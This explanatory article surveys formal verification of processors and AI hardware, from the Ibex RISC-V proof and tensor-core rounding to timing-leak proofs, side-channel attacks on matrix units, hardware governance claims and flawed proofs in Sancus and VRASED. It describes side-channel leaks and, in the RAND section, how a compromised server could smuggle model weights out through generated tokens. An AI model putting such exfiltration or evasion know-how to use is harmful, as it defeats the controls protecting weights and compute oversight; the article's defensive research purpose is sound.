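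Ploix and colleagues did not attempt to prove the multiply and divide instructions. They assumed that memory never reports an error and that nobody enters debug mode, since the Sail text describes neither. The proof therefore doesn't cover the debug requests that had made Darbari's checks fail. Ploix's team verified instruction fetch separately, by showing that an instruction leaves the fetch queue with the same address it had when it entered.

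The team that verified Ibex also changed the specification. In a few places, the original Sail specification requires one behavior where the English text of the standard allows two, and Ibex implements the one that Sail excludes. The theorem is therefore about the edited copy, and anyone relying on it should compare that copy with the official Sail specification.

lowRISC argues that any security property of RISC-V now holds of Ibex as well. That seems right for properties about what the core reads and writes, with the exclusions above. It doesn't extend to secrets that leak through timing, because Sail contains no timing.

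The proof originally ran on Jasper, a commercial model checker from Cadence. In January 2026 lowRISC announced that it had reproduced the whole proof with free tools. The parser Slang reads the RTL, and the synthesis program Yosys reduces the design and about 900 properties to a compact file of logic gates. The model checker rIC3 then proves the properties in groups, assuming the groups it has already proved. Because of the invariants, most properties need only 1- or 2-induction. The run takes under 45 minutes on a good machine, and lowRISC repeats it automatically as Ibex changes. Outsiders can also run it without buying a license, but lowRISC still recommends Jasper for finding out why a property fails.

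In *Formal Verification for Processor Cores*, a set of slides for a student talk, Ploix puts the effort at about three years. His timeline shows most of the work falling in three summers, and he had several collaborators, so the figure is hard to convert into person-months.

### Earlier and larger processors

The Ibex work grew out of Gao and Melham's *End-to-End Formal Verification of a RISC-V Processor Extended with Capability Pointers* (2021), a proof about CHERI-Flute, a 64-bit RISC-V core with capabilities and a five-stage pipeline. No compiler from Sail existed at the time, so they translated the relevant parts by hand into more than 1,000 lines of SystemVerilog and almost 100 properties. Because of that labor, they limited the proof to the 80-odd capability instructions and left out the ordinary RISC-V ones. They also did not specify the processor's state after an instruction fails,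 which can happen in more than a dozen ways. They did prove that an instruction cannot succeed when it should fail, which matters most for memory protection.

Gao and Melham describe seven bugs. The designers had developed one function, which changes the address in a capability, by trial and error with two automatic test generators, but the tests missed a corner case that the function mishandled. The designers' first repair mishandled a different corner case. Gao and Melham then rewrote the function, proved it correct and gave it to the designers, who adopted it. The full set of proofs ran in under two hours on a 24-core machine. For liveness, they proved that a new instruction enters the execute stage within nine cycles if memory responds within two, except in three special waiting states.

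Both cores are small, but Ploix and his colleagues are now working on CVA6-CHERI, a 64-bit core that can run Linux, according to lowRISC's *CHERI-Mocha Secure Enclave*. In *COSMIC verification* (March 2026), Ploix and van der Maas reported that they had proved the register results of three groups of instructions and found five bugs. They had not yet verified control registers, the program counter, exceptions or memory. For a core this size, the compiled specification was too big and slow to use at every intermediate step, so they compared those steps with a copy of the core's own execute stage.

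Arm has worked on larger processors but accepted weaker results. Its engineers applied a similar method to eight of its processors, including some that execute instructions out of order, and found bugs in all eight. Ploix and colleagues point out that those proofs were bounded and did not cover exceptions or memory management.

### How AMD and Intel came to prove arithmetic

The Pentium bug gave chip companies a reason to prove their arithmetic correct. In 1995, while AMD was preparing its K5 processor, J Moore and Matt Kaufmann, developers of the theorem prover ACL2, worked with AMD's Tom Lynch on the small program inside the chip that performs division. They proved that it always returns the correctly rounded quotient, assuming that the chip's adder and multiplier worked. David Russinoff later proved the correctness of the algorithms for multiplication, division and square root in AMD's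 K7, sold as the Athlon.

Intel's early published proofs covered single units, and later ones covered larger parts of the processor. Gao and Melham mention a proof by Roope Kaivola and colleagues for the Pentium 4's floating-point divider, and call Kaivola's later work on the Core i7 a landmark. Intel used formal verification instead of ordinary testing for the Core i7's execution cluster, the part of each core that carries out the arithmetic and logic of every instruction. In their 2009 paper, Kaivola and colleagues put the effort at about twenty person-years. The project did not cover the rest of the core, such as the parts that fetch instructions and decide their order.

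These engineers had the large advantage of a precise specification. The IEEE 754 standard requires addition, multiplication, division and square root to return the exact result, rounded by a stated rule. Any two correct dividers therefore return the same bits for the same inputs and rounding rule, so it is clear what a proof must show.

### Why matrix arithmetic lacks a target

A floating-point number consists of a string of binary digits, the significand, and a power of two to multiply it by. The 32-bit format fp32 keeps 24 significant binary digits, and the 16-bit format fp16 keeps 11. The matrix units in AI chips, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores and AMD matrix cores, usually take fp16 or even smaller numbers and compute

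d = c + a_1 b_1 + a_2 b_2 + … + a_k b_k,

where c is a running total, often in fp32. The products of fp16 numbers cause no trouble, because two 11-digit significands multiply to at most 22 digits. The difficulty is in the sum.

The order of additions can change the result even when every addition is correctly rounded. For example, the exact value of 1 + 2^−24 + 2^−24 is 1 + 2^−23, which fp32 can represent. Adding the two small terms first gives this exact answer. Adding from left to right under the usual rounding rule gives 1, because 1 + 2^−24 lies halfway between two fp32 numbers and rounds down to 1, and the second addition rounds the same way.

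Tensor cores instead shift all the terms to line up with the largest, cut off the digits that fall past the end, and add what remains in one step. On NVIDIA's Volta generation (2017), the adder keeps 24 digits, so both small terms are lost and the result is 1. Ampere, two generations later, keeps one more digit, so the result is 1 + 2^−23.

"Compute AB + C" is therefore too vague a specification for an exact proof. The specification has to state how many products the unit adds at once, how many digits it keeps, and when and how it rounds. A designer could prove an error bound instead, but two chips can satisfy the same bound and still give different answers, so the bound doesn't guarantee that repeating a computation on other hardware will give the same result.

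Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, explain that rounding after every addition, as IEEE 754 would require, needs extra circuitry that AI workloads may not justify. A newer standard from the Open Compute Project specifies the low-precision number formats but not the arithmetic. In its programming documentation, NVIDIA describes the order of accumulation, the rounding and the treatment of very small inputs as "unspecified".

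### Specifications recovered from outside

Valpey, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to fill the gap by experiment in *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication*. They wrote competing guesses about how a tensor core behaves as formulas, then used an SMT solver, which is a SAT solver extended to handle numbers, to find inputs on which two guesses would give different results. They ran those inputs on a real GPU and ruled out the guesses that didn't match its output.

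One such input is a counterexample to an earlier study's conclusion that tensor cores round toward zero. Since 2 − 2^−40 is just below 2, rounding toward zero should give the next fp32 number down, 2 − 2^−23. Volta instead returns 2, because the small term is lost during the shift, before rounding. The difference appears only when the terms have opposite signs, which is probably why hand-made tests had missed it.

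Valpey and colleagues also used their formal model to prove properties of software. One published method for getting fp32 accuracy from fp16 tensor cores was supposed to improve on an older one, but in under five minutes the solver found inputs on which it does worse. The solver took just over a minute to show that Volta's five-term adder needs three extra bits at the top for carries, but after six hours it had produced no result for the corresponding question about Ampere's nine-term adder.

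The details of the arithmetic change in newer chips. *Hawkeye* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, adds 16 products and the running total in one stage, while Ampere uses two. Khattak and Mikaitis modeled eleven NVIDIA GPUs, up to the B200. They built each model from targeted tests, compared it with the chip on random and specially designed inputs, and revised it until no mismatch remained. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani, 2026) applies the same method to three AMD generations. It reports that the MI100 adds four fp16 products and the running total exactly and rounds once, although an earlier study had found only three extra digits. The MI100 also supports the smallest fp16 numbers, but its successor, the MI200 series, does not.

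These models have matched the hardware on about ten million random inputs. That is good evidence about typical behavior, but it doesn't prove that they match on every input. Sixteen products of 8-bit numbers have about 10^77 possible inputs. The Pentium's divider gave a wrong answer about once in nine billion random divisions, so ten million random trials would have had roughly a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault. The specially designed inputs improve the odds, but only for faults somebody has thought of.

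A recovered model also describes what the chip does, which may include its mistakes. The vendor could adopt the model as a specification and then try to prove that its RTL meets it. Outsiders without the RTL can prove theorems about the model and test whether the chip matches it.

### From a small core to an accelerator

The larger configurations of Ibex have roughly 60,000 simple gates, or about a quarter of a million transistors. A Blackwell GPU has 208 billion transistors according to NVIDIA, around 800,000 times as many. That ratio exaggerates how much harder a GPU is to verify, because much of a GPU is memory and most of the rest is copies of the same circuits. For example, an H100 has 528 tensor cores of the same design, so a proof about one applies to all of them.

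The small control processors that run an accelerator's firmware are the blocks most clearly feasible to verify, since some are close to Ibex in size and complexity. They are also a good place to start because much of a chip's security depends on them. Once a core is verified, its RTL can be used in proofs about firmware. In *Formal Verification of Capability-Safety in the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor*, Rosemeyer (2025) ran the compiled code of one security-critical operating-system routine on the CHERIoT-Ibex RTL inside a model checker and found that the routine leaked a protected pointer when an exception occurred.

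A company that has the RTL and writes an exact specification can also verify individual arithmetic units. AMD and Intel did this for operations harder than multiplication. It still takes specialist methods, as the gap in the Ibex proof shows. OX-FV, a temporary Oxford laboratory that ran from May to August 2026, listed multiplication and division for CHERIoT-Ibex and CVA6-CHERI among its current projects, along with floating-point and vector operations. A tensor core that adds 16 products at once is harder to verify than any of these, though a designer can split the problem at internal signals that Valpey and colleagues could not see.

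The parts that connect the copies are much harder to verify. A GPU's schedulers switch among thousands of threads, its caches have to give all of those threads a consistent view of memory, and its network carries requests that can arrive out of order. Ibex was feasible to verify partly because the verified configuration has a three-stage pipeline, no cache and no virtual memory, and sends its memory requests in a predictable order. Nobody appears to have published a similarly complete proof for a whole commercial AI accelerator.

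## Proving that AI hardware keeps secrets and enforces rules

A processor can compute exactly what its instruction set specifies and still leak a secret through how long it takes. The Ibex theorem doesn't rule this out, and neither would a proof that a tensor core rounds correctly. A proof of secrecy has to cover what an observer can learn, and a proof that a chip enforces rules has to cover what untrusted software can change.

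### Secrecy compares two runs

The rule "the chip is never locked with its debug port open" can be checked one run at a time, and a single bad run refutes it. Showing that a chip leaks its key requires comparing two runs. Suppose a chip holds the binary key 1011 and at some point puts 1011 on an output wire. The wire may be leaking the key, or it may belong to a counter that has just reached eleven. To find out, an engineer has to change the key and run the chip again with everything else the same. If the output changes, it depends on the key.

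The engineer therefore takes two copies of the circuit, A and B, gives them the same public inputs, and lets the secrets differ. If the observer sees the same thing in both copies, whatever the secrets are, then the observation cannot help in guessing them. Write s for the state of a copy, p for its public inputs and o for everything the observer sees. For all pairs of runs and every tick t, the design must satisfy:

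if s_A(t) = s_B(t), and p_A(u) = p_B(u) for all u ≥ t, then o_A(u) = o_B(u) for all u ≥ t.

*A Scalable Formal Verification Methodology for Data-Oblivious Hardware* (Deutschmann, Müller and colleagues, 2023) uses this formula for secrets that arrive as inputs. For a key stored inside the chip, the two starting states are equal except in the registers that hold the key.

The formula compares the copies at every tick, so it can detect timing leaks. Cheang (2023), in *Formal Specification and Verification of Secure Information Flow for Hardware Platforms*, contrasts this requirement, called observational determinism, with a form of non-interference that compares only the ends of two runs. That form can miss a timing leak because a slow run and a fast run can end with the same results.

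Two copies of a circuit form one larger circuit, and "o_A and o_B never differ" is an ordinary safety property of that larger circuit. Existing model checkers can therefore search for leaks, though they have twice as many registers to handle. The construction resembles the miter used in equivalence checking, except that both halves are the same design and some of their inputs differ.

### A multiplier that skips zeros

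Many trained networks contain a lot of zero weights, and a multiplier can save time by checking for zeros first. Suppose a multiplier normally takes four cycles but finishes in one if either operand is zero. Its inputs are a public start signal, a secret weight w and a number x. A register n counts the remaining cycles, and the output wire "done" is 1 when n is 1.

- n' = 1 if start arrives and w or x is 0
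- n' = 4 if start arrives and neither is 0
- otherwise n counts down to 0 and stays there

Both copies begin with n = 0 and receive the start signal and x = 5. Copy A has the weight 0 and copy B has the weight 3. One tick later n is 1 in A and 4 in B, so "done" is 1 in A and 0 in B, which is a counterexample to secrecy. Both copies still deliver the right product, 0 in A and 15 in B, so the design would pass any proof of correct arithmetic.

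The leak grows when the chip multiplies a whole row of weights one after another. With k weights, z of them zero, and no zero inputs, the total time is 4k − 3z cycles. An observer who measures 196 cycles for a row of 64 weights knows that 20 of them are zero. A customer who chooses the inputs can learn more by setting all but one of them to 0. The row then takes 67 cycles if the weight at that position is nonzero and 64 if it is zero, so 64 such queries reveal where all the zeros are, though not the values of the other weights.

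Real chips leak in this way. *THOR* (Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on AMX, the matrix unit in recent Intel server processors. The attack uses only software, needs no special privileges, and recovered the sparsity of the weights attached to 64 inputs within 50 minutes. *FeatureBleed* (2026) reports that AMX runs faster on data with more zeros. Many networks turn all negative intermediate values into zeros, so the number of zeros depends on the data as well as on the weights. The *FeatureBleed* attack reveals attributes of private records that a model looks up, and the paper reproduces the leak on NVIDIA's A100 GPU.

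To repair the multiplier, the designer sets n' to 4 whenever start arrives. The next value of n then depends only on n and start. If both are equal in the two copies, n stays equal, and "done" is equal too. Because this holds at every tick, it proves secrecy for runs of any length, even if w and the product differ completely between the copies. But if half the weights are zero, the repaired multiplier takes four cycles where the original averaged two and a half, so a designer under commercial pressure may well keep the leaky version.

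### Unique program execution checking

In a real design, nobody knows in advance which registers behave like n and which like w. Unique program execution checking (UPEC) is a method for sorting them and completing the proof on the RTL. Researchers in Kaiserslautern, including Kunz, originally built it to detect flaws like Spectre and Meltdown, which were publicized in 2018. Kunz and colleagues explain that fast processors execute some instructions before establishing whether the program will reach them, and discard the results if it doesn't. Instructions whose results are discarded can still leave traces, for example in the cache, which an attacker can read by timing later operations. UPEC checks that a program's execution is unique, meaning that it is the same whatever the protected memory contains.

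Programs can also leak secrets without speculation, and a chip designer is not responsible for those leaks. Cheang therefore compares four runs. If two runs with different secrets look the same on a processor that doesn't speculate, the corresponding two runs on the speculating processor must also look the same.

Deutschmann and colleagues adapted UPEC to secrets that a program is allowed to process, such as the weights in the multiplier. Their method lets an operation's timing vary as long as it doesn't depend on anything secret. Their tool assumes that all registers in the two copies start out equal and checks whether they are still equal one tick later. Usually some differ, and the engineer decides whether those registers merely hold data or control what the chip does next. If they merely hold data, the engineer drops the requirement that they be equal and runs the check again. If a difference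 has reached a control register or a control output, the chip has a leak, unless the tool found the difference by starting from a state the chip can never reach.

The first counterexample for a SHA-512 hash accelerator showed differences in two buffers for intermediate results. After several rounds, only five of the 37 register groups, including a busy flag and two counters, still had to be equal. The other 32 could hold any values without affecting the timing. An experienced engineer can finish such a proof in less than an hour.

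If the engineer wrongly classifies an internal control register as data, the proof is still safe, because the difference will eventually reach an output and the tool will report it. Mistakes about the outer wires are more dangerous. If someone marks a secret input as public, the tool gives both copies the same secret and finds no difference. The tool will also miss a leak on a wire that nobody listed as observable. Anyone relying on such a proof should therefore first ask which inputs were marked secret and which wires were listed as observable.

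| Design | Bits of state | Does timing depend on data? | Longest proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-512 accelerator | 2,162 | No | Under 1 second |
| ZipCPU divider | 142 | Yes | 11 seconds |
| Ibex, data-independent mode | 1,021 | Only for some memory accesses | 6 min 40 s |
| CVA6 processor | 682,849 | Yes, for division, branches, jumps and memory accesses | 3 h 7 min |

Multiplication is hard for tools that compare circuits, but it caused no trouble in these proofs because the solver only has to determine where the two copies can differ, without computing the product. For CVA6, the team also removed large components from the model and checked only the signals that enter them, which reduced the model to 24,000 bits.

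Some leaks were in places where programmers would not look. On SCARV, another small processor, a program's running time can depend on the value it stores, because a write to certain addresses sets a timer that later interrupts the program. Ibex has a mode that should make the timing of every instruction independent of its data. Even in that mode, the core splits a memory access into two requests if the address is misaligned, so an observer can distinguish aligned from misaligned accesses. lowRISC clarified its documentation and said it would consider a fix.

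*VeriCHERI* (2024) describes a related method, which exposed two security bugs and a timing leak in CHERIoT-Ibex. The leak let an attacker probe only two bits at any protected address, but Ploix's proof could not have exposed it.

### Leaks in accelerators

In 2025 the Kaiserslautern group turned to AI hardware, using formal verification to search RTL for weaknesses that would help someone steal a model (Ali, Deutschmann and colleagues, *Security Risks in AI Accelerators*, 2025). *A Holistic and Open-Source Approach to Efficient, Secure and Reliable AI Hardware* (Sotiropoulos, Frombach and colleagues, 2026) reports that the search covered FINN, a framework that generates a dedicated circuit for a given neural network, and a systolic array, a grid of multiply-and-add cells that pass numbers to their neighbors at each tick. In the systolic array, the proof attempt uncovered a timing leak caused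 by an optimization meant to save power.

The problem came from a power-saving feature, which is unsurprising because skipping unnecessary work saves energy, and whether work is unnecessary often depends on the data. Sotiropoulos and colleagues call the method fully automated and scalable to real designs, but both designs they name are far smaller than a commercial GPU.

An accelerator can also help an attacker spy on the rest of the chip. *MCU-Wide Timing Side Channels and Their Detection* (Müller, Duque Antón and colleagues, 2023) extended UPEC to whole microcontrollers and showed that an attacker can use an accelerator to record another program's memory accesses. Checking the processor and the accelerator separately could miss such a leak, because it arises from the memory they share.

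Leaks through power consumption are much harder to exclude. The usual defense is masking, which splits each secret w into random parts, such as r and w − r, so that no single part reveals anything about it. Verifying a masked circuit requires proving that the signals an attacker could probe have the same probability distribution for every secret, which is harder than comparing two runs. Sotiropoulos and colleagues tested two verification tools on masked multipliers. Under the stricter model of what an attacker can measure, one tool took 220 seconds for 3-bit operands and more than 24 hours for 4-bit ones. The other handled 4 bits in two seconds, but both failed at 5 bits. The multipliers in AI chips commonly take 8- or 16-bit numbers.

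### Who may give the accelerator orders

Engineers verify rules about control with the same kind of comparison, but with the roles reversed. Kunz and colleagues define integrity of operation as the requirement that an untrusted party cannot change the result or timing of a protected operation. The engineer therefore lets the untrusted part behave differently in the two copies and proves that the protected part behaves identically.

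In *UPEC-Driven Design of Access Control* (2023), Mehmedagić, Fadiheh and colleagues used this approach to design the access controls of OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust. They ran the check, fixed the problems it revealed, and repeated this 19 times until the proof succeeded. They report that the work took three person-months, with most checks taking about five minutes and the longest taking 11 hours. The design had 14 million bits of state, far more than the few hundred that Kunz and colleagues gave as the limit for full model checking. One-tick comparisons scale so well because the solver does not have to compute which states the chip can reach.

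NVIDIA has published the RTL of one accelerator, the NVIDIA Deep Learning Accelerator (NVDLA), so outsiders can examine how it handles requests. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) studies the module through which the rest of the chip configures NVDLA. A request to this module has 50 bits: a 16-bit address, 32 bits of data, and two bits that specify the type of request, so no bits identify the sender. The wire that signals whether the module is ready to accept a request is fixed at 1, so it always signals that the module is ready.

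Hasan and colleagues had a language model write the tests and ran 31 requests in simulation. The module forwarded 30 of them to other parts of the accelerator, including parts that control access to memory. The other request went to an unused address. They claim only that this module performs no check of its own, since a chip built around NVDLA may filter requests before they reach the module.

The 31 simulated requests are not a proof, and the request format is stronger evidence. The module receives no information about the sender, so it cannot tell authorized senders from unauthorized ones. A proof of access control would have to cover the surrounding chip and show that no untrusted component can reach this module. Whoever integrates NVDLA into a product has the RTL needed for that proof, but a buyer usually doesn't. Hasan and colleagues suggest filtering requests earlier or adding the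 sender's identity to each request.

### Isolation software and the chip beneath it

Confidential computing relies on both hardware and software for isolation. A security monitor is a small program that runs with the highest privileges, divides memory among customers and controls every switch between them. *Towards a Formally Verified Security Monitor for VM-based Confidential Computing* (Ozga, Hunt and colleagues, 2023) describes how IBM Research plans to verify one. The method is to write the monitor in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, translate it automatically for the theorem prover Coq, and prove there that it matches a formal model and preserves the invariants needed for isolation. The paper includes part of the model and an example from the code.

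The plan starts from eight axioms about the chip. Among other things, it assumes that only software at the highest privilege level can reconfigure the security hardware, and that the chip protects the first boot code from changes. It also assumes that the chip can block the processor and peripheral devices, which in a server would include a GPU, from accessing confidential memory, and that the monitor can read the secret seed used for attestation and then lock it until the next reset.

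A designer could try to prove most of these axioms on the RTL. The seed lock is similar to the debug-port lock, where one wrong cycle was enough to break the property. The most demanding axiom is that the processor can clear all traces of earlier execution from its internal state. It concerns pairs of runs, because after the clearing a program must behave identically whatever the previous customer did. If the clearing misses any cache, buffer or predictor on the chip, the isolation fails even though the proof about the monitor remains valid.

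IBM's later system, ACE, is a security monitor for embedded RISC-V processors. Ozga, Hunt and colleagues (2025) proved in *ACE* that a core part of the monitor is memory-safe, but had not finished the full verification. They assume that the hardware is correct and that traces are completely cleared, and they exclude physical attacks. They simplified the design to keep the remaining proofs manageable. ACE divides memory once, at start-up, and creates a protected virtual machine in a single call, so the monitor never has to handle a partly created one. This design wastes some memory and suits embedded systems with a fixed set of programs better than a cloud whose customers change.

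*Security Verification of Low-Trust Architectures*, by Tan, Fisseha and colleagues, describes a design that doesn't require trusting any software on the server. Secret data stay encrypted everywhere except inside a small hardware unit, which decrypts the operands, performs one operation, and encrypts the result again with fresh random bits. The unit has no instructions for branching on a secret or using one as a memory address, because either would reveal something about the secret. It also must not take shortcuts such as finishing early when multiplying by zero.

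Tan and colleagues proved by hand that no program built from these instructions can reveal a secret if the hardware has certain properties. They then used a commercial tool to check the RTL of seven versions of the unit for those properties, and the tool caught the flaws in the four faulty versions. The result covers every program, including malicious ones, so a customer does not need to inspect the operator's software.

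Different secrets produce different encrypted results in this unit, so a proof cannot require two runs to be strictly equal. The argument therefore depends on the strength of the cipher. It also assumes a good random number generator, a safe way to deliver keys, and an attacker who cannot measure power consumption or tamper with the unit's internal state. For AI, the greater obstacle may be overhead. A value of up to 64 bits takes up 128 bits once encrypted, and every operation requires decryption and encryption. That seems a poor fit for a chip designed to do enormous numbers of small multiplications.

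### Three claims about AI chips

People who want to govern AI through hardware often begin with claims in ordinary language. Three of these claims show what a designer would have to prove.

**Only approved firmware starts.** "Approved" has to mean something the chip can test, such as carrying a valid signature from the manufacturer. Suppose a register called ok records that the check has passed, and the processor may start only when ok is 1. An attacker could submit genuine firmware, wait for the check, and overwrite the memory before the processor starts. The rule for ok must prevent this:

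ok' = (ok or check_passed) and not write

Here "write" is 1 whenever anything changes the firmware memory. The inductive invariant is that if ok is 1, the memory holds validly signed firmware. This is true after reset because ok is 0. If ok is 1 after a later tick, nothing changed the memory during that tick, and either ok was already 1 or the check just passed. In both cases the memory holds validly signed firmware. A real check takes many cycles, so the full proof also has to rule out writes while the check is running. An old version with a known flaw would still pass because its signature is valid, so the designer needs another rule about version numbers to exclude it.

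**Keys never reach an output.** Proving this involves comparing two copies of the chip that hold different keys and checking that their outputs match. If the chip signs attestation reports, the outputs will differ because a signature depends on the key. The designer therefore has to exempt the signature while requiring everything else to match, including when the signature appears. A separate proof can show that the signing unit computes the standard algorithm, and cryptographers have to vouch for that algorithm. If the exemption is too broad and covers, for example, the whole output bus, the chip could send out the key and still pass.

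**A usage counter never misses an operation or runs backwards.** Let e_i be 1 in any tick in which tensor core i completes an operation. For the H100's 528 cores, the counter C must follow the rule

C' = C + e_1 + e_2 + … + e_528.

A simpler circuit that adds 1 whenever any core finishes would miss 527 operations if all 528 cores finished together. The counter also needs enough bits. If every core completed one operation per tick, at a billion ticks a second, a 64-bit counter would return to zero after a little over a year, while an 80-bit counter would last more than 70,000 years.

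Power loss is harder to handle because it clears ordinary registers. A proof that begins at reset does not cover the count before the reset, so an operator could erase the record by switching the chip off. One solution is for the chip to save, before each block of 10^15 operations (about half an hour's work at the rate above), the total it will have reached at the end of the block. After a power cut, it resumes from that number, which may be too high but is never too low, provided that nobody can restore an older saved value. An integrity proof must also show that firmware cannot alter C, by comparing two copies of the design that perform the same operations under different firmware.

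If a manufacturer proved all three properties, a government could believe that a chip had performed, say, 10^19 operations under signed firmware, but it would not know from the count what the operations were for. Training a model and answering users' questions both consist largely of matrix multiplications. Approved firmware will run whatever program the operator loads, and a large training run uses thousands of chips, each with a counter that records only its own operations. An operator might also move some of the arithmetic to circuits that the rule for C leaves out. Attestation can identify the program by its hash, but someone still has to read the program and decide what it does. Nobody can yet express "this is a training run above the permitted size" as a property that a model checker can test.

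### Confining trust to a small part

ACE's designers expect the size of a proof to grow with the square of the size of the specification. By that estimate, a component with a specification one-tenth the size would need a proof one-hundredth the size. That is a reason to make a system's security depend on as little of the system as possible.

*Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), from the American research organization RAND, applies this idea to a whole building. It proposes facilities that run trained models while protecting them from the most capable states. The design divides the system into separate realms connected by data diodes, which are links whose hardware lets information travel in only one direction. Formally verified protocols govern what passes between realms. Components that need high assurance have only the features their task requires, which makes formal methods practical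 for them.

If a GPU sits in a realm whose only exits are small verified components, nobody has to verify the whole GPU, because a flaw in its scheduler cannot by itself send the weights to an outsider. But answers have to leave the realm, and a compromised server could hide pieces of the weights in them. If it hid one bit in each token (a fragment of text) and produced a million tokens a second, it could smuggle out a terabyte in about three months. A diode pointing outward would let all of it through, so the components at the exit have to limit how much leaves and in what form.

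The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* divides up the work in a similar way for a different purpose. It aims to check what a data center has been computing, a question that a usage counter leaves open. Fast hardware that nobody has to trust fully does the heavy work of repeating computations, while small trusted components do the hashing and comparing and control what information passes. Network taps collect the evidence, and inspectors check random samples of it.

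RAND considers its proposed data centers feasible with proven technology and recommends starting on detailed designs and prototypes. The data centers are inflexible because connections are limited, the software is fixed, and few people may enter. RAND therefore recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use. Most commercial AI runs in data centers that change their software constantly and serve anyone who pays, and a much larger part of those systems has to be trusted.

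## Why a proved design can still fail

A security proof shows that a design does not leak secrets, provided that the circuit behaves as the model describes and the attacker can do only what the model allows. A chip can therefore leak even if its proof contains no mistake. The specification may be wrong or incomplete, or the model may omit something that the real circuit does. An attacker may have an ability that the model excludes, or get in through an unverified part next to the verified one. The proof itself is also sometimes wrong, because a person made a reasoning error or a tool translated the design into the wrong formula.

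In *Mind the Gap*, Bognar, Van Bulck and Piessens (2022) looked for such failures in Sancus and VRASED, two security architectures whose designers had published proofs. Both are research prototypes built on the same small open-source microcontroller, so anyone can read the RTL.

### Sancus and VRASED

VRASED combines hardware and software for remote attestation. Sancus isolates a program's code and data from the rest of the system in protected regions of memory called enclaves. The Sancus proof concerns interrupts, which make a processor pause its current program and run another routine. The processor finishes the current instruction first, so an attacker who times the interrupt can learn how long that instruction took, which may depend on a secret. A version of Sancus published in 2020 adds waiting time to hide the difference.

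The designers proved on paper that interrupts then give an attacker no extra power. Write A for an attacker who cannot interrupt the enclave, A* for one who can, and T(s) for an enclave that holds the secret s. The sign ≡ means that the attacker sees no difference. The theorem is:

if A[T(0)] ≡ A[T(1)], then A*[T(0)] ≡ A*[T(1)].

A programmer who has made a program safe against A doesn't need to defend it separately against A*. An enclave can still leak secrets if its program already leaks without interrupts.

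Bognar and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the Sancus proof, compared the proofs with the designs by hand. They looked for behavior that would break an assumption of the proofs, then ran test programs on a cycle-by-cycle simulation of the RTL. They found many attacks on the two architectures, each of which violated a property the designers had proved.

They traced the attacks to three causes: circuits that differed from their models, attackers with abilities that the models left out, and errors in deduction. The last were presumably in VRASED's proof, since nobody had yet found a mistake in the Sancus proof, according to a later paper. One of the subtler attacks used direct memory access, which lets a device reach memory without going through the processor. A model in which the attacker is only a program does not cover such a device.

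In Sancus, besides the attacks that relied on missing abilities, there were seven mismatches between model and circuit:

| In the model | In the RTL |
|---|---|
| Returning from an interrupt does not slow the next instruction | The next instruction takes one extra cycle |
| No instruction takes more than six cycles | One takes seven |
| An interrupted enclave resumes only once | Software can resume it several times |
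| The interrupt routine cannot restart the enclave | It can |
| There is a single enclave | Software can create several |
| An enclave cannot access unprotected memory | It can |
| An enclave cannot change how interrupts behave | It can |

The first two defeat the added waiting time, which the designers had calculated for instructions of at most six cycles. The fifth is the use of several enclaves, which the theorem doesn't cover but which isn't a defect in itself.

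All seven flaws are visible in the RTL, so a perfectly manufactured chip would have them too. The Sancus proof was about a handwritten abstract model, whereas the Ibex proof used the RTL itself, where each instruction takes its actual number of cycles.

Bognar and colleagues published patches for the circuit flaws but called them ad hoc. The patches remove particular flaws without addressing why they arose, and do not guarantee that there are no others. The problems may also extend beyond the two prototypes. At least three later architectures, RATA, APEX and PURE, derive from VRASED and base their security arguments on its arguments, so people who rely on them also rely on VRASED's proof.

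### Learning the model from the circuit

In *Bridging the Gap*, Busi, Focardi and Luccio (2024) automated the search for mismatches in Sancus. Their tool, ALVIE, runs programs on a simulator generated from the RTL and works out a state machine that would respond the same way. The user lists the actions available to the attacker and the enclave. ALVIE then learns four machines, one for each combination of two attackers and two secrets, and a model checker tests whether the theorem holds for them.

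To test a guess at one of these machines, the tool tries random sequences of actions and revises the guess if the simulator responds differently. The r-th guess has to survive

(1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + r ln 2)

sequences, rounded up. With ε and δ both set to 0.01, that means 530 sequences for the first guess and 1,154 for the tenth. A machine that passes is, with 99% confidence, wrong on at most 1% of sequences drawn in the same way. Attackers don't choose their actions at random, though, so this guarantee has the same weakness as Intel's estimate that one division in nine billion would go wrong. When ALVIE finds a flaw, the evidence is much stronger, because the tool also produces a program that reproduces it.

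ALVIE rediscovered six of the seven mismatches and confirmed, within these limits, that the patches had removed them and that later versions had not brought them back. It could not test the seventh because it could not yet create several enclaves. But the theorem was still false for the latest version of Sancus. In the model, an enclave that breaks a memory rule or asks for a reset raises an exception that every attacker can see. In the circuit, the processor restarted instead, and only an attacker who could use interrupts could tell when.

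One repair is to make the circuit raise exceptions, as the model does. This keeps the theorem true but makes some programs less safe. They begin to leak even to an attacker without interrupts, and the theorem guarantees nothing about programs that do. The alternative is to ignore forbidden accesses and resets. Busi and colleagues think this would make Sancus more secure, but the circuit would then differ from the model and need a new proof.

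### A theorem that was false

Later in 2024, *Exceptions Prove the Rule*, by Busi, Degano and colleagues, found that the theorem was false even for a Sancus processor that followed the model. Five of the paper's seven authors had worked on the original proof.

The mistake concerned the timing of exceptions, which in the model take effect when the instruction that causes them ends. Suppose a program takes one of two paths depending on a secret. On one path, two one-cycle instructions run before a four-cycle instruction that causes an exception. On the other, the first instruction causes the exception and takes six cycles. Both exceptions occur after six cycles, so an attacker can tell the paths apart only by using interrupts, which the processor can respond to between short instructions but not in the middle of a long one.

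The proposed repair starts the exception a fixed six cycles after the offending instruction begins. The exceptions then come after eight cycles on one path and six on the other, and both attackers can see the difference. The secret is again no safer, but a programmer who considers only the simpler attacker will now notice the leak.

The researchers wrote the original proof by hand and now recommend machine-checked proofs. A theorem prover would have rejected the false theorem, but it would not have exposed the seven-cycle instruction, because the proof would still have used a model without that instruction.

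### How a correct processor can leak

Sancus leaked partly because its circuit did not match its model, but Spectre and Meltdown can work without such a mismatch. Kunz and Stoffel point out in *Microarchitectures as Root-of-Trust in Computing Systems* that these attacks do not change the results the instruction set prescribes and show up only in timing.

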